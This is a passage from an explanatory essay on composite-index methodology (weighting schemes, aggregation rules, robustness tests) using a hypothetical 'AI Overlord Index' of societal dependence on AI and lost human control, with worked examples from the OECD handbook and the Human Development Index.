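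Latent-variable models are more useful within a dimension, where several sources measure one thing. Suppose three surveys estimate how many firms use AI, with different amounts of error. The unobserved components model, which the OECD handbook describes, gives more weight to the more precise surveys:

weight = (1 / error variance) / (1 + the sum of 1 / error variance over all surveys)

If the hidden variable has a variance of 1 and the error variances are 0.25, 0.5 and 1, the weights are 50%, 25% and 12.5%. The remaining 12.5% goes to the average for all countries, which makes the estimate less sensitive to noisy data.

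The model has to estimate the error variances from how well the surveys agree, and it assumes that their errors are independent. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) points out that indicators can agree because they share a bias. If two of the three surveys leave out the self-employed, they may agree closely, and the model would then give the least weight to the survey that includes everyone.

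### Giving each country the weights that suit it best

Benefit-of-the-doubt weighting gives each country its own weights, chosen to make it look as good as possible, so no country can blame a low score on unfair weights. *An Introduction to 'Benefit of the Doubt' Composite Indicators* (Cherchye, Moesen and colleagues, 2007) explains the reasoning. If a country does well on one dimension compared with other countries, it probably regards that dimension as a priority.

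With two dimensions, a computer solves this problem for each country in turn:

- Choose w₁ and w₂, neither of them negative, to make w₁ × (the country's first score) + w₂ × (its second score) as large as possible.
- With those same weights, no country's total may exceed 1.

The weights don't have to add up to 1. Suppose Country A scores 80 and 20 on two dimensions, Country B scores 20 and 80, and Country C scores 50 on both. Country A can choose weights of 1/80 and 0, which give Country A a total of 1, Country B 0.25 and Country C 0.625. Country B can also reach 1 by choosing weights of 0 and 1/80. Country C can choose 1/100 for both weights, which gives all three countries a total of 1. All three therefore get the top score. If the same weights of 0.75 and 0.25 applied to every country, they would score 65, 35 and 50.

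The weights may not be unique either. Country A also gets a total of 1 with the weights computed for Country C, and with many combinations in between. The OECD handbook found the same problem in the Technology Achievement Index, where Finland, Sweden and the United States all scored 1.

An advantage of the method is that the indicators don't need a common scale. In an example from Cherchye and colleagues, the United States had 289 patents per million people and received $130.0 in royalties per thousand people, while Sweden had 271 patents and $156.6. A simple average puts Sweden ahead, but expressing royalties in a currency worth two dollars puts the United States ahead. Benefit-of-the-doubt weights adjust to the change of currency, so both countries score 1 in either currency.

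When an index measures something harmful, the builder must decide whether the "best" weights are those that give a country a high score or a low one. If a high score means high dependence, the standard calculation gives each country the weights that make it look most dependent. To give countries the benefit of the doubt, the builder must first reverse the scores, for instance by subtracting them from 100. The table adds Country D, which scores 80 and 0.

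| Country | Dependence scores | Result if the highest scores count as best | Result if the lowest scores count as best |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 and 20 | 1 | 0.84 |
| B | 20 and 80 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 50 and 50 | 1 | 0.92 |
| D | 80 and 0 | 1 | 1 |

Countries B and D are among the most dependent by one calculation and among the least by the other. The argument about priorities doesn't apply here, because a country whose hospitals can't work without AI probably didn't choose that as a goal.

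Limits on the weights reduce the problem. *Weight Constrained DEA Measurement of the Quality of Life in Spanish Municipalities* (González, Cárcaba and Ventura, 2016) applied the method to 393 towns and cities. The paper notes that without limits, essentials such as health or education can get a weight of zero, so it required a minimum contribution from each dimension. It found that the exact limits mattered much less than having some, because scores under different limits were highly correlated. In the example above, requiring each weight to be at least half the other would lower Country D's result from 1 to 0.89 when high scores count as best. But choosing the limits requires the kind of judgement that the method was meant to avoid.

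The method also works badly for tracking one society over time. If the builder treats each month as a separate country, any month that sets a record in one dimension can score 1, because the method can put all of that month's weight on that dimension. If the dimensions kept rising, the index would be 1 every month.

A worst-case version gives each country the weights that produce its lowest score relative to the leader. Countries A and B would each score 20/80, or 0.25, Country C would score 50/80, or 0.63, and Country D would score 0. This version rewards countries without a weak dimension, but the builder has to define "worst case" carefully. *Revisiting worst-case DEA for composite indicators* (Athanassoglou, 2015) argues that an earlier formula doesn't quite capture the worst case, and shows that the earlier formula and the paper's own sometimes give different results on the same energy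 data.

Entropy weighting gives the most weight to the indicators that differ most between countries. If every country would lose 30% of its freight output without AI, freight gets a weight of zero, however much people would suffer. Entropy weighting may help an index builder who only wants to spread countries out in a ranking. *The Use of Information Entropy and Expert Opinion* (Libório, Karagiannis and colleagues, 2024) compared entropy weights for 17 business costs with the opinions of ten experts. For 41% of the costs, the entropy weight fell outside the range the experts gave.

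### Weights from an outcome

Regression, unlike the other methods, uses data on an outcome that the index should predict. The builder measures this outcome and estimates how much each indicator contributes to it. When a suitable outcome exists, this is the most principled of the statistical methods, because the weights are based on facts about consequences.

Suppose researchers study several hundred firms that lost access to AI for a day, and find that this equation fits best:

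hours lost per worker = 0.2 + 0.02 × (percentage of tasks done with AI) − 0.01 × (percentage of staff who can do those tasks by hand)

A firm that does 50% of its tasks with AI and has trained 20% of its staff would lose 0.2 + 1.0 − 0.2 = 1 hour per worker. One percentage point of AI use adds as much loss as two points of training prevent. These weights need no anchors, because if the builder recorded AI use as a fraction instead of a percentage, the coefficient would rise from 0.02 to 2 and the predictions would stay the same. The loss is already known for these firms, but the index can estimate it for firms that have never had an outage.

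The choice of outcome is still a judgement, because hours, dollars and deaths would each give different weights. Well-being researchers often use reported happiness as the outcome, an approach that Decancq and Lugo classify as a hybrid of facts and values. Lost hours are a natural outcome for dependence, but lost human control has no equally natural one.

The data also have to meet demanding conditions. Researchers must measure the outcome separately from the indicators, since an outcome that already includes AI use would make use look important whatever its real effect. The cases must resemble those the index will cover. Firms can postpone work during a one-day outage, so the equation above might badly underestimate the loss from a 30-day withdrawal. And if two indicators nearly always move together, researchers can't tell which of them causes the loss, and small changes in the sample can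 move the weight from one to the other.

Leaving out an important indicator distorts the remaining weights. Mukundan and colleagues give the standard formula for two indicators:

estimated effect of the first = its true effect + (effect of the omitted one × covariance of the two / variance of the first)

Suppose the researchers have no data on training, and firms whose share of tasks done with AI is 10 points higher have a share of trained staff that is 5 points lower on average. The estimated effect of AI use is then 0.02 + (−0.01 × −0.5) = 0.025 instead of 0.02. The equation may still predict losses well on average, but if a firm trained all its staff and kept using AI as before, its score would not improve even though it had become much less dependent.

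One society rarely provides enough data over time for a regression. With twelve measures and a constant, a regression on 13 months of data would fit any outcome perfectly, even an unrelated one. A longer series helps only if the measures move independently. Unrelated series that drift often appear to predict each other, which economists call spurious regression and Onatski and Wang treat as parallel to the problem they study. The AI Overlord Index has twelve measures, 48 months of mostly rising data and no separately measured outcome, so regression couldn't supply its weights. A comparison of firms, hospitals or regions that had lost access to AI would be a much better source of weights.

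### Finding redundancy and errors

These calculations are worth running even when the weights come from elsewhere, because they can expose mistakes that experts might miss. If two indicators have a correlation of 0.95, their second principal component accounts for only 0.05 of a total variance of 2. The builder should then check whether both indicators rely on the same survey, or whether one could be dropped with little loss. For an index over time, the check should cover changes as well as levels, since two rising series will look redundant even if they measure unrelated things.

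An unexpected minus sign may mean that someone forgot to reverse an indicator's scale. In an index where high scores mean dependence, for example, the share of staff who can work without AI has to count negatively. A minus sign may also reflect a real difference between the indicator and the others. In the Technology Achievement Index, exports have a correlation of −0.11 with the total of the other indicators. Removing them raises Cronbach's alpha, a measure of how consistently the indicators move together, from 0.70 to 0.77. This justifies checking the export data and asking why the index includes them, but isn't enough reason to remove them.

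Large prediction errors in a latent-variable model deserve the same attention. If an AI model does well on every mathematics benchmark but one, it may have a real weakness, or someone may have entered the score as 9% instead of 90%.

Low benefit-of-the-doubt scores are the most informative. Many countries may tie at 1, but a country that scores 0.6 with the weights that suit it best can't exceed 60% of the leader's total with any other weights.

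## Combining the dimensions into one number

In a weighted average, a low score in one dimension offsets a high score in another, at a rate set by the weights. Statisticians call this compensation. It is right for losses in dollars, because a country that would lose $200 million in freight and nothing in advertising has the same total loss as one that would lose $100 million in each. It is harder to defend for lost control, because being free to choose an electricity supplier doesn't make up for being unable to vote out the government.

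The aggregation rule, the formula that combines the scores, determines how much compensation an index allows. In the table, each s is a score from 0 to 100 for dependence or lost control, and each w is a weight.

| Rule | Calculation | View of dependence or lost control |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | w₁s₁ + … + wₙsₙ | Losses add up, and safety in one area offsets loss in another |
| Geometric mean of the scores | s₁^w₁ × … × sₙ^wₙ | The problem is serious only if it affects every area |
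| Geometric mean of what remains | 100 − (100 − s₁)^w₁ × … × (100 − sₙ)^wₙ | Every area is essential, and losing one completely means losing everything |
| Worst dimension | The highest s | Society is only as safe as its weakest point |
| Threshold count | Share of organisations that cross enough thresholds × average share of thresholds they cross | An organisation either is dependent or isn't |
| Pairwise majority | For each pair of cases, the total weight of the dimensions in which one scores higher | Only the order of the scores matters, not the distance between them |

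The OECD handbook compares a country that scores 21, 1, 1 and 1 on four equally weighted indicators with one that scores 6 on all four. Both have an arithmetic mean of 6, but their geometric means are 2.14 and 6. Gaining one point on a weak indicator would raise the unbalanced country's geometric mean by 19%, while a one-point gain would raise the balanced country's by only 4%. A geometric mean therefore gives governments more reason to improve their weakest indicators.

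The exchange rate between dimensions is constant in an arithmetic mean but changes with the scores in a geometric one. One point on dimension 1 is worth

(w₁ / s₁) / (w₂ / s₂)

points on dimension 2. With equal weights, a point on a dimension that scores 10 is worth eight points on a dimension that scores 80.

There are also rules in between. Both means are special cases of one formula:

index = (w₁s₁^p + … + wₙsₙ^p)^(1/p)

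In a power mean, setting the exponent p to 1 gives the arithmetic mean, and moving p towards 0 gives the geometric mean. A large negative p brings the result close to the lowest score, and a large positive p brings it close to the highest. Choosing p is as much a judgement as choosing weights. *Methodological choices for reflecting strong sustainability in composite indices* (2024) argues that such choices should follow from the concept behind the index. For example, if a theory holds that machines can't replace forests, a high score for machines shouldn't offset a low score for forests.

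### Averaging what people have lost or what they have left

High scores are good in the OECD's example but bad on an index of lost control, which reverses the effect of a geometric mean. Suppose two countries are each scored on lost control in two equally weighted areas.

| | Country A: 90 and 10 | Country B: 50 and 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 50 | 50 |
| Geometric mean of lost control | 30 | 50 |
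| 100 minus the geometric mean of remaining control | 70 | 50 |

Country A scores 90 for lost control in one area, where its people have almost no say, and 10 in the other. The geometric mean of these scores is only 30, because the 10 pulls it down, so the country's overall loss of control looks small. The geometric mean of the control that remains, 10 and 90, is also 30, but this corresponds to a lost-control score of 70, which reflects the severe loss in the first area.

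The choice of formula depends on whether institutions can stand in for each other. If they can, it is reasonable for a good score to hide a bad one. Suppose people can challenge an AI system's decisions in court or in parliament, and each route independently fails to correct half of the wrong decisions. If either route is enough, 25% of wrong decisions stand, and it makes sense to multiply the two failure rates. If both the court and parliament have to agree to a correction, 75% stand, and it makes sense to multiply the two success rates, which gives the 25% that are corrected.

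The next table applies four rules to the Bureau of AI's scores and weights for the AI Overlord Index, before brakes are applied. The values for remaining control in the five dimensions are 34.7, 49.0, 75.2, 83.5 and 45.7, and their weighted geometric mean is 51.1.

| Rule | October 2026 | If what AI does on its own rose to 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 45.9 | 57.0 |
| Geometric mean of the scores | 41.1 | 47.1 |
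| 100 minus the geometric mean of remaining control | 48.9 | 100 |
| Worst dimension | 65.3 | 100 |

The last column shows the result each rule gives for a complete loss of control. If AI were fully in charge of what it does on its own, the geometric mean of the scores would still be below 50, but the geometric mean of remaining control would give a loss of 100.

That formula can be too sensitive when one dimension nears 100, though. If money and compute rose to 99, the overall loss would be 67.7. One more point in that dimension would raise the overall loss to 100, even though the dimension's weight is only 12%, because its remaining control would be zero and multiplying by zero gives zero whatever the weight. The index would then show a total loss of human control as soon as Big Tech's spending reached an anchor that somebody chose. Setting p to 0.5 for remaining control avoids the jump.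 The present loss would be 47.4, and it would rise to 57.0 with money and compute at 99 and to 58.5 at 100.

Chojecki (2025), in *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI*, uses a weighted geometric mean to combine ten measures of an AI system's abilities, including planning, memory and physical embodiment. This is meant to penalise lopsided systems, which is reasonable for a measure of all-round ability. The scale would mislead as a measure of danger, because an AI system without a body would score poorly even if it made every decision in a country's tax offices.

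A pilot index from 2026 shows how much the choice can matter in a ranking. It rates how vulnerable 27 countries are to AI-amplified democratic backsliding, a slide towards authoritarian rule that AI makes worse. Its five dimensions are economic inequality, the information environment, the defection of elites, state capacity and polarisation. They draw on 29 AI-specific indicators and 88 general indicators of democratic health. Scores range from 28.6 for China to 86.2 for Denmark, and higher scores mean lower vulnerability.

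The pilot's makers chose an arithmetic mean for simplicity. Their ranking almost always held up when they changed how they filled in missing data, scaled the indicators or set the weights, but not when they switched to a geometric mean. That switch moved New Zealand from 10th to 19th because of its relatively weak score on polarisation.

Since high scores are good here, the geometric mean penalises weak spots, as it should. But polarisation was the lowest-scoring driver for every country in the top two thirds of the ranking, and its indicators agreed with each other far less than those of the other drivers. The geometric mean therefore gave extra influence to the least reliably measured driver. New Zealand's fall could reflect a real weakness, a poor measure of polarisation, or both.

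### Why units matter

When indicators are in different units, changing one unit can reverse a ranking based on their arithmetic mean. Suppose case A scores 1 and 10 on two indicators, and case B scores 4 and 6. A has the higher mean, 5.5 to 5. If the first indicator is converted to a unit one-tenth the size, A's score on it becomes 10 and B's becomes 40, so B now has the higher mean, 23 to 10.

| | Case A | Case B | Higher sum | Higher product |
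|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 1 and 10 | 4 and 6 | A, 11 to 10 | B, 24 to 10 |
| First indicator in a unit half the size | 2 and 10 | 8 and 6 | B, 14 to 12 | B, 48 to 20 |
| First indicator with its zero point moved by 20 | 21 and 10 | 24 and 6 | A, 31 to 30 | A, 210 to 144 |

Changing the unit doubles both products, so B still ranks first by product. Moving the zero point adds 20 to both sums, so A still ranks first by sum. Sums therefore preserve the ranking when only the zero point is arbitrary, and products preserve it when only the unit is. Replacing the sum with an arithmetic mean, or the product with a geometric mean, doesn't change the order.

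Welsch, in *Constructing Meaningful Sustainability Indices*, gives a real example of a change of units reversing the trend in an average. In the Netherlands between 1980 and 1985, sulphur dioxide pollution fell from 210 to 200 kilograms per hectare and phosphorus pollution rose from 306 to 310 kilotons. The arithmetic mean of the two numbers fell from 258 to 255. Expressing phosphorus as the amount of nitrogen that would do the same damage multiplies its figures by ten, and the arithmetic mean then rises from 1,635 to 1,650. The geometric mean falls by 1.8% with either unit.

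Ebert and Welsch (2004), in *Meaningful environmental indices*, worked out which rules give the same ranking whatever units the builder picks. The answer depends on what kind of scale the indicators have:

- Tonnes and dollars have a natural zero, but people can choose the unit of each separately. The geometric mean works for such indicators, as long as every value is above zero.
- If the indicators share a unit and only their zero points are arbitrary, the weighted arithmetic mean works.
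- Temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit has an arbitrary zero and an arbitrary unit. If every indicator is like this, the only consistent rule is to rank by one of them and ignore the rest.

Mixing types of scale can be just as bad. Some indices of water quality combine temperature with the weight of pollutants, and Welsch shows that no such combination gives consistent comparisons. An index of dependence on AI can easily run into the same problem if it combines a count of code changes, which has a natural zero, with the Epoch Capabilities Index, whose zero and unit are both set by convention.

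Putting every dimension on a scale from 0 to 100 doesn't solve this by itself, because arbitrary anchors have the same effect as arbitrary units. The aggregation rule determines which anchors the builder has to defend. For example, doubling one dimension's upper anchor halves its scores. If the index is a geometric mean of the scores, every month's result then falls by the same percentage, so the order of the months stays the same. If the index is instead a geometric mean of remaining control, the lower anchor has no effect on the order.

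This doesn't make the date for the end of human control reliable, because that date depends on the level of the index as well as the order of the months. A builder who wants to expose complete losses by averaging remaining control also needs a defensible upper anchor, a point at which people really have no control left. The AI Overlord Index has more trouble justifying this anchor than any other.

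### The price of a year of life

The best-known dispute about aggregation concerns the Human Development Index. The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) used an arithmetic mean of health, education and income until 2010, and then switched to a geometric mean:

index = (health × education × income)^(1/3)

The Human Development Index combines three scores, each running from 0 to 1. UNDP's *Human Development Report 2025 technical notes* (2025) list the ingredients as life expectancy, years of schooling and national income per person. UNDP switched from the arithmetic mean of the scores to their geometric mean so that a good score in one dimension would no longer fully offset a bad score in another.

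Ravallion (2011), in *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index*, calculated how much extra income per person would keep a country's index constant under the new formula if life expectancy fell by a year. The amount was $0.51 a year in Zimbabwe, $5.51 in Liberia and about $9,000 in the richest countries. It was over 17,000 times higher in the richest country than in the poorest, although income was only 460 times higher. The switch to a geometric mean had reduced this implied value of a year of life in all but eight of 169 countries.

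The figure for Zimbabwe follows from the formula. Income enters the index as a logarithm, and small changes leave the index constant when they raise one score and lower another by the same percentage. The value of a year of life is therefore

income × ln(income / lowest income on the scale) / (life expectancy − lowest life expectancy on the scale)

Zimbabwe's income was about $176 per person and its life expectancy about 47 years, while the scales started at $163 and 20 years. The formula therefore values a year of life at 176 × ln(176/163) / 27, or about $0.50. Zimbabwe's income was so close to the bottom of the scale that about 50 cents more would have raised its income score by nearly 4%, enough to offset the loss of a year of life. If the income scale had started at $100, a year of life would have been worth about $3.70. Ravallion also found that different limits would have made the valuations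 less sensitive to the new formula.

Francisco Rodriguez defended the change for UNDP in the post *What the New HDI tells us about Africa* (2010). He argued that the index measures people's capabilities, not their welfare, so its exchange rates don't put a value on a life. He also objected that an arithmetic mean keeps the exchange rate between health and the other dimensions constant, although a country should care more about improving health after a health crisis such as an HIV epidemic.

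Ravallion (2010), in *Human Development Index Debate Round 2*, replied that UNDP couldn't dismiss the exchange rates as irrelevant while changing the formula to alter them. This seems right, because whatever an index is supposed to measure, its formula determines whether a country that gives up a year of life expectancy for $0.52 of income moves up or down. Under the 2010 formula, Zimbabwe would have moved up by making that trade.

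The argument from epidemics supports limiting compensation, but not this way of doing it. Ravallion preferred an index developed by the economist Satya Chakravarty, which raises each score to a power below 1 and then takes an arithmetic mean, so that a very low score has less extreme effects. *The ‘Troubling Tradeoffs’ Paradox and a Resolution* later found that Chakravarty's indices have more sensible exchange rates, while the Human Development Index produces more sensible rankings. The paper traces both problems to particular assumptions and shows how to build an index without them.

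An index of remaining control could have the same problem as Zimbabwe's income score. Suppose people still have 60 points of control over the courts and 1 point over online advertising, with equal weights. If control over advertising rose from 1 to 2 while control over the courts fell from 60 to 30, the geometric mean would stay at 7.7. Few people would give up half their control over the courts for a little more control over advertising. Before publishing a geometric mean, the builder should work out a few exchange rates like this one, especially for dimensions near zero.

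### Counting the organisations that cross several thresholds

Sabina Alkire and James Foster developed a counting method to measure poverty, and UNDP's global Multidimensional Poverty Index uses it. The method sets two kinds of cut-off. The first decides whether a person is deprived on each indicator, for example because nobody in the household has finished six years of school. The second sets how many deprivations make someone poor. In UNDP's index, a person is poor if the indicators on which they are deprived have at least a third of the total weight. The final score is

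share of people who are poor × average share of deprivations among the poor

The same method could count dependent organisations. Suppose an index builder checks every hospital in a country for four equally weighted conditions: the hospital would lose more than 10% of its output without AI, its staff can't do the work by hand, it has only one AI supplier, and nobody there has practised switching the AI off. A hospital counts as dependent if it meets at least two conditions. The table compares two countries with 100 hospitals each.

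| | Country X | Country Y |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals that meet all four conditions | 40 | 0 |
| Hospitals that meet two | 0 | 60 |
| Hospitals that meet one | 0 | 40 |
| Hospitals that meet none | 60 | 0 |
| Average of the four national percentages | 40% | 40% |
| Counting method, at least two conditions | 40% | 30% |
| Counting method, at least three conditions | 40% | 0% |

In both countries, 40% of hospitals meet each condition, so averaging the national figures gives the same result for both. But Country X has 40 hospitals with no fallback, whereas every hospital in Country Y has at least two forms of protection. The counting method captures this difference because it assesses each hospital before adding up the results. It therefore requires data on all four conditions from the same hospitals, which separate national surveys don't provide.

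Counting also avoids the problem with units. A hospital that passes a threshold in dollars passes the equivalent threshold in euros. But the method ignores how far past the threshold an organisation is. The OECD handbook illustrates this with a simpler rule that counts indicators above a threshold. If the threshold is 20% above the mean, countries that are 25% and 30% above the mean count equally.

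The thresholds can also matter a lot. In the AI Overlord Index for October 2026, the dimensions that score above 50 have 66% of the weight. Raising the threshold from 50 to 52 would reduce that share to 44%, because the dimension for what AI can do scores 51.0. For hospitals, the builder can at least look for a threshold with practical meaning, such as the loss at which a hospital has to turn away emergency patients.

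### Ranking by pairwise majority

In a pairwise majority, each dimension counts as a vote for whichever of two cases scores higher on it. The builder adds up the weights of the votes for each case, splitting the weight of any tied dimension equally between the two. Giuseppe Munda and Michela Nardo developed the version that the OECD handbook describes.

This approach is easy to apply to the AI Overlord Index. Between September and October 2026, scores rose for what AI does on its own and for money and compute, stayed the same for what AI can do, and fell slightly for the other two dimensions.

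| | Weight for October | Weight for September |
|---|---|---|
| Published weights | 32 + 12 + 11 = 55% | 20 + 14 + 11 = 45% |
| Equal weights | 50% | 50% |
| Published weights, with differences of up to 0.2 points counted as ties | 72% | 28% |

October ranks higher under the published weights, but the two months tie under equal weights. A fall of 0.1 points in how much we rely on AI counts as much as any other change, which is hard to justify when the data are noisy. Treating tiny differences as ties makes the result for October much clearer, but it requires someone to choose a threshold for "tiny".

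Pairwise comparison allows no compensation between dimensions. It counts a huge lead in one dimension the same as a narrow lead, so a huge lead can't make up for falling behind in several others. The weights can therefore measure how important each dimension is, as most readers assume they do, instead of how much of one dimension offsets a loss in another. The handbook adds that no dimension should have more than half the weight, since it would then decide every comparison. In the AI Overlord Index, the dimensions for what AI can do and what it does on its own together have 54% of the weight, so merging them would create a dimension that could outweigh all the others combined.

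The votes can also form a cycle. In an 18th-century example from the Marquis de Condorcet, 60 voters (or indicators) prefer A to B by 33 to 27, B to C by 42 to 18, and C to A by 35 to 25. Munda and Nardo's method chooses the order that agrees with the most votes over all pairs. Here that order is B, C, A, with 27 + 42 + 35 = 104 votes, which overrides the narrowest majority, A over B. Some cycles end in a tie, and checking every order takes a lot of computing because even ten countries can be ranked in 3,628,800 ways.

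Different rules for combining the dimensions can produce very different rankings from the same data. The OECD handbook applied three of them to the Technology Achievement Index for 23 countries, with equal weights each time.

| | Arithmetic mean | Pairwise majority | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finland | 1st | 3rd | 2nd |
| Korea | 5th | 9th | 16th |
| Norway | 12th | 6th | 11th |
| Belgium | 14th | 17th | 9th |

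Korea had one of the highest patent figures, but its internet indicator was only 4.8, compared with 200.2 for Finland. An arithmetic mean lets the patent figure offset much of this weakness, while a geometric mean penalises it heavily.

For a monthly index, pairwise voting has a more serious flaw. Welsch gives an example with three pollutants:

| | Pollutant 1 | Pollutant 2 | Pollutant 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
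| Period 1 | 2 | 6 | 3 |
| Period 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Period 3 | 1 | 5 | 5 |

Two of the three pollutants rise from period 1 to period 2, and two rise from period 2 to period 3, so pollution seems to get worse twice. But two of the three are lower in period 3 than in period 1. A monthly index of lost control that used this majority rule could show a rise every month and still show a fall from the first month to the last.

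A pairwise vote also produces only a ranking, not a score. In *The Ordinal Input for Cardinal Output Approach of Non-compensatory Composite Indicators*, Greco, Ishizaka and colleagues (2019) propose turning pairwise comparisons into a score by extending the Borda count, in which a country earns more points the higher it ranks on each indicator. They call the result non-compensatory, but the OECD handbook classifies the Borda count as fully compensatory, because a high rank on one indicator can offset a low rank on another. Anyone who uses such a score should therefore check whether it allows this kind of offsetting.

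### When several parts fail together

A weighted average assumes that the trade-off between two dimensions doesn't depend on the levels of the other dimensions. This assumption often fails in nature. The OECD handbook cites experiments in which sulphur dioxide, nitrogen oxides, ammonia and ozone together damaged plants substantially more than the sum of their separate effects. Similarly, losing control of the courts, the press and parliament at once might be worse than the sum of three separate losses.

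The European Central Bank uses a rule of this kind in its Composite Indicator of Systemic Stress. It measures stress in five parts of the financial system: money markets, bond markets, equity markets, foreign exchange markets, and banks and other financial intermediaries. The indicator is higher when stress in these parts moves together, because a crisis in one market is easier to contain than a crisis in all of them. For two parts, the formula is

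index = (w₁s₁)² + (w₂s₂)² + 2 × correlation × w₁s₁ × w₂s₂

Stress runs from 0 to 1, and the correlation comes from recent data, so it changes over time. With equal weights, the results are:

| Stress in the two parts | Correlation | Index |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and 0 | Any | 0.16 |
| 0.8 and 0.8 | 0 | 0.32 |
| 0.8 and 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.48 |
| 0.8 and 0.8 | 1 | 0.64 |

When stress spreads to the second part, the index doubles if the two are uncorrelated and quadruples if they move in step.

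Kulveit and colleagues argue that losses in one area spread to others, which is a reason to treat lost control in a similar way. If people lose economic power, the state and culture could serve as a backup, but companies' growing influence over both may weaken them just when people need them.

In the court and parliament example, each institution fails to correct half of wrong decisions. If they fail independently, and either can correct a decision alone, 25% of wrong decisions stand. Now suppose both rely on the same AI model for advice and therefore miss the same errors. Each still fails half the time, so an index that averages their scores wouldn't change, but 50% of wrong decisions now stand. Only a rule that accounts for joint failures would show that the second institution no longer adds protection.

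The central bank's formula would capture this poorly because it relies on correlations over time. Financial stress comes and goes, but all five dimensions of the AI Overlord Index have risen since 2022, so their correlations would be close to 1 whether or not one loss causes another. With every correlation at 1, the formula squares the weighted average. The total before brakes would be 21.1 instead of 45.9, and the total a year earlier would be 10.3 instead of 32.1. At that pace, the index would reach 100 in early 2034 instead of September 2030, even though the formula is meant to make joint losses more alarming.

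A bonus for joint losses could also count the same loss twice. If companies' money has already reduced voters' influence, a good measure of political control includes that loss, and the bonus would add it again. Kulveit and colleagues argue, in part, that losses in one area will later cause losses in another. That is a reason to expect scores to rise in future years, but it doesn't justify raising this year's score.

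The builder of a dependence index doesn't need a special rule for combining the dimensions, because modelling the withdrawal of AI from all sectors at once already gives the joint loss in dollars.

The rule for combining losses of control should give extra weight to joint losses, but only where institutions serve as backups for each other. The evidence should come from individual decisions. Researchers could sample wrong decisions by AI systems and record every route by which people tried to reverse them. The share of these decisions for which every route failed would measure the joint loss directly.

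## Testing how far the result depends on the builder's choices

Some conclusions hold whatever weights the builder chooses. One case dominates another if it scores at least as high in every dimension and higher in at least one. The dominant case then ranks higher under any positive weights. All five dimensions of the AI Overlord Index started at 0 in November 2022 and were above 0 in October 2026, so October 2026 dominates November 2022 and the index rises between those dates under any positive weights.

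One month is certain to rank at least as high as another under every possible set of weights only if it scores at least as high on every dimension, which is called dominance. Foster, McGillivray and Seth (2012) prove this in *Rank Robustness of Composite Indices* by showing that a month that scores lower on any dimension ranks lower when that dimension gets all the weight. They also show that dominance doesn't depend on the scales, because moving an anchor or switching to logarithms doesn't change which of two months scored higher on a dimension.

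October 2026 doesn't dominate September. The five dimensions changed by +2.4, 0, −0.1, −0.2 and +3.4, and the two small falls are enough to break the rule. But the weights would have to be strange to reverse the result. The least favourable case splits all the weight between what AI does on its own, which rose by 2.4, and what AI broke, which fell by 0.2. If AI autonomy has a weight of w, the total falls when

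2.4w < 0.2(1 − w),

which means that w is below 7.7%. The index before brakes can therefore fall only if the two rising dimensions together weigh less than about 8%, and their published weights add up to 44%. For the headline figure the limit is about 11%, because the brakes gauge also rose in October.

### Measuring how robust a lead is

Foster and colleagues turn this reasoning into a measure that runs from 0 to 100%:

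robustness = A / (A + B)

A is the lead under the published weights. B is the largest lead the trailing case could have under any weights, which equals its largest lead on a single dimension. October leads September by 1.13 points before brakes, and September's largest lead on any dimension is 0.2 points, so the robustness is 1.13/(1.13 + 0.2), or 85%. The builder could replace up to 85% of the published weighting with any other set of weights without October falling behind.

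Foster and colleagues applied the measure to the Human Development Index for 2004, which was then an arithmetic mean of three equally weighted dimensions.

| Comparison | Lead | Other country's largest lead on one dimension | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia over Sweden | 0.006 | None | 100% |
| Iceland over the United States | 0.012 | 0.031, on living standards | 27.9% |
| Ireland over Canada | 0.006 | 0.037, on health | 14.3% |

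The size of a lead doesn't reliably show how robust it is. Australia and Ireland have the same lead, but Australia's holds under any weights, while Ireland's disappears if health counts for somewhat more. Across all 177 countries, 69.7% of the comparisons were fully robust and about 92% had a robustness of at least 25%. Among the top ten countries, only 4 of the 45 comparisons were fully robust and 20 reached 25%. An index like this can separate rich countries from poor ones with confidence, but it provides little basis for ranking the fourth country above the sixth.

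A high share of robust comparisons shows that the index's dimensions rank cases similarly, not that the index is good. Five near-copies of one survey would easily produce a high share. Foster, McGillivray and Seth (2013), in *Composite Indices*, link the share to Kendall's tau, a measure of how far two rankings agree. With two dimensions and no ties, the share of pairs in which one case scores higher on both dimensions is (1 + tau)/2, so a tau of 0.6 makes 80% of comparisons fully robust.

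### Limits on the weights

Few people would defend giving a single component all the weight. In *Composite indices, alternative weights, and comparison robustness*, Seth and McGillivray (2018) start from agreed minimum and maximum weights for each component, then test whether countries' improvements over time in the Human Development Index hold for every set of weights within those limits.

For the AI Overlord Index, people might agree that each dimension should get between 10% and 40% of the total weight. A weighted average always reaches its extremes at the corners of the permitted range, so a few calculations are enough to find the highest and lowest results. Even the weights least favourable to October put it 0.5 points above September before brakes. The level is much less certain, because October's headline figure could be anywhere from 27.4 to 45.6.

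### Drawing weights at random

A range shows what is possible, but not how unusual the extremes are. To find out, the builder can draw thousands of sets of weights at random and calculate the index for each. One way to get five weights is to cut a line at four random points and use the lengths of the pieces, which makes every possible set equally likely. For the AI Overlord Index, the results are:

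- 80% of the sets put October's headline figure between 28.3 and 45.9.
- The average is 37.4.
- 99.3% of the sets rank October above September before brakes.

The index therefore rises in October under almost any weights, but its value of 40.5 depends on which weights are used.

In *σ-µ efficiency analysis*, Greco, Ishizaka and colleagues (2018) report each case's average score over all admissible weights and the standard deviation of those scores, which they interpret as instability. A country that scores 50 on both of two dimensions has an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 0, while a country that scores 80 and 20 has the same average but a standard deviation of 17.3. The second country's data may be just as accurate, but its score is unstable because people who weight the dimensions differently would disagree about it.

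Results from random weights still depend on how the builder divides the index into dimensions. With five dimensions, each gets 20% on average, so the average result is the same as with equal weights. Merging two dimensions would change that average, just as it would change an equally weighted index. Random draws are good for finding out which conclusions are fragile, but there's no special reason to treat their average as the right answer.

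### Varying every choice at once

Weights are only one of the builder's choices, and a fuller test varies all of them. Saisana, Saltelli and Tarantola (2005), in *Uncertainty and sensitivity analysis techniques as tools for the quality assessment*, set out the standard approach, which they recommend using while the index is still under construction. Uncertainty analysis measures how much the result varies, and sensitivity analysis finds out which choices cause the variation. The steps are:

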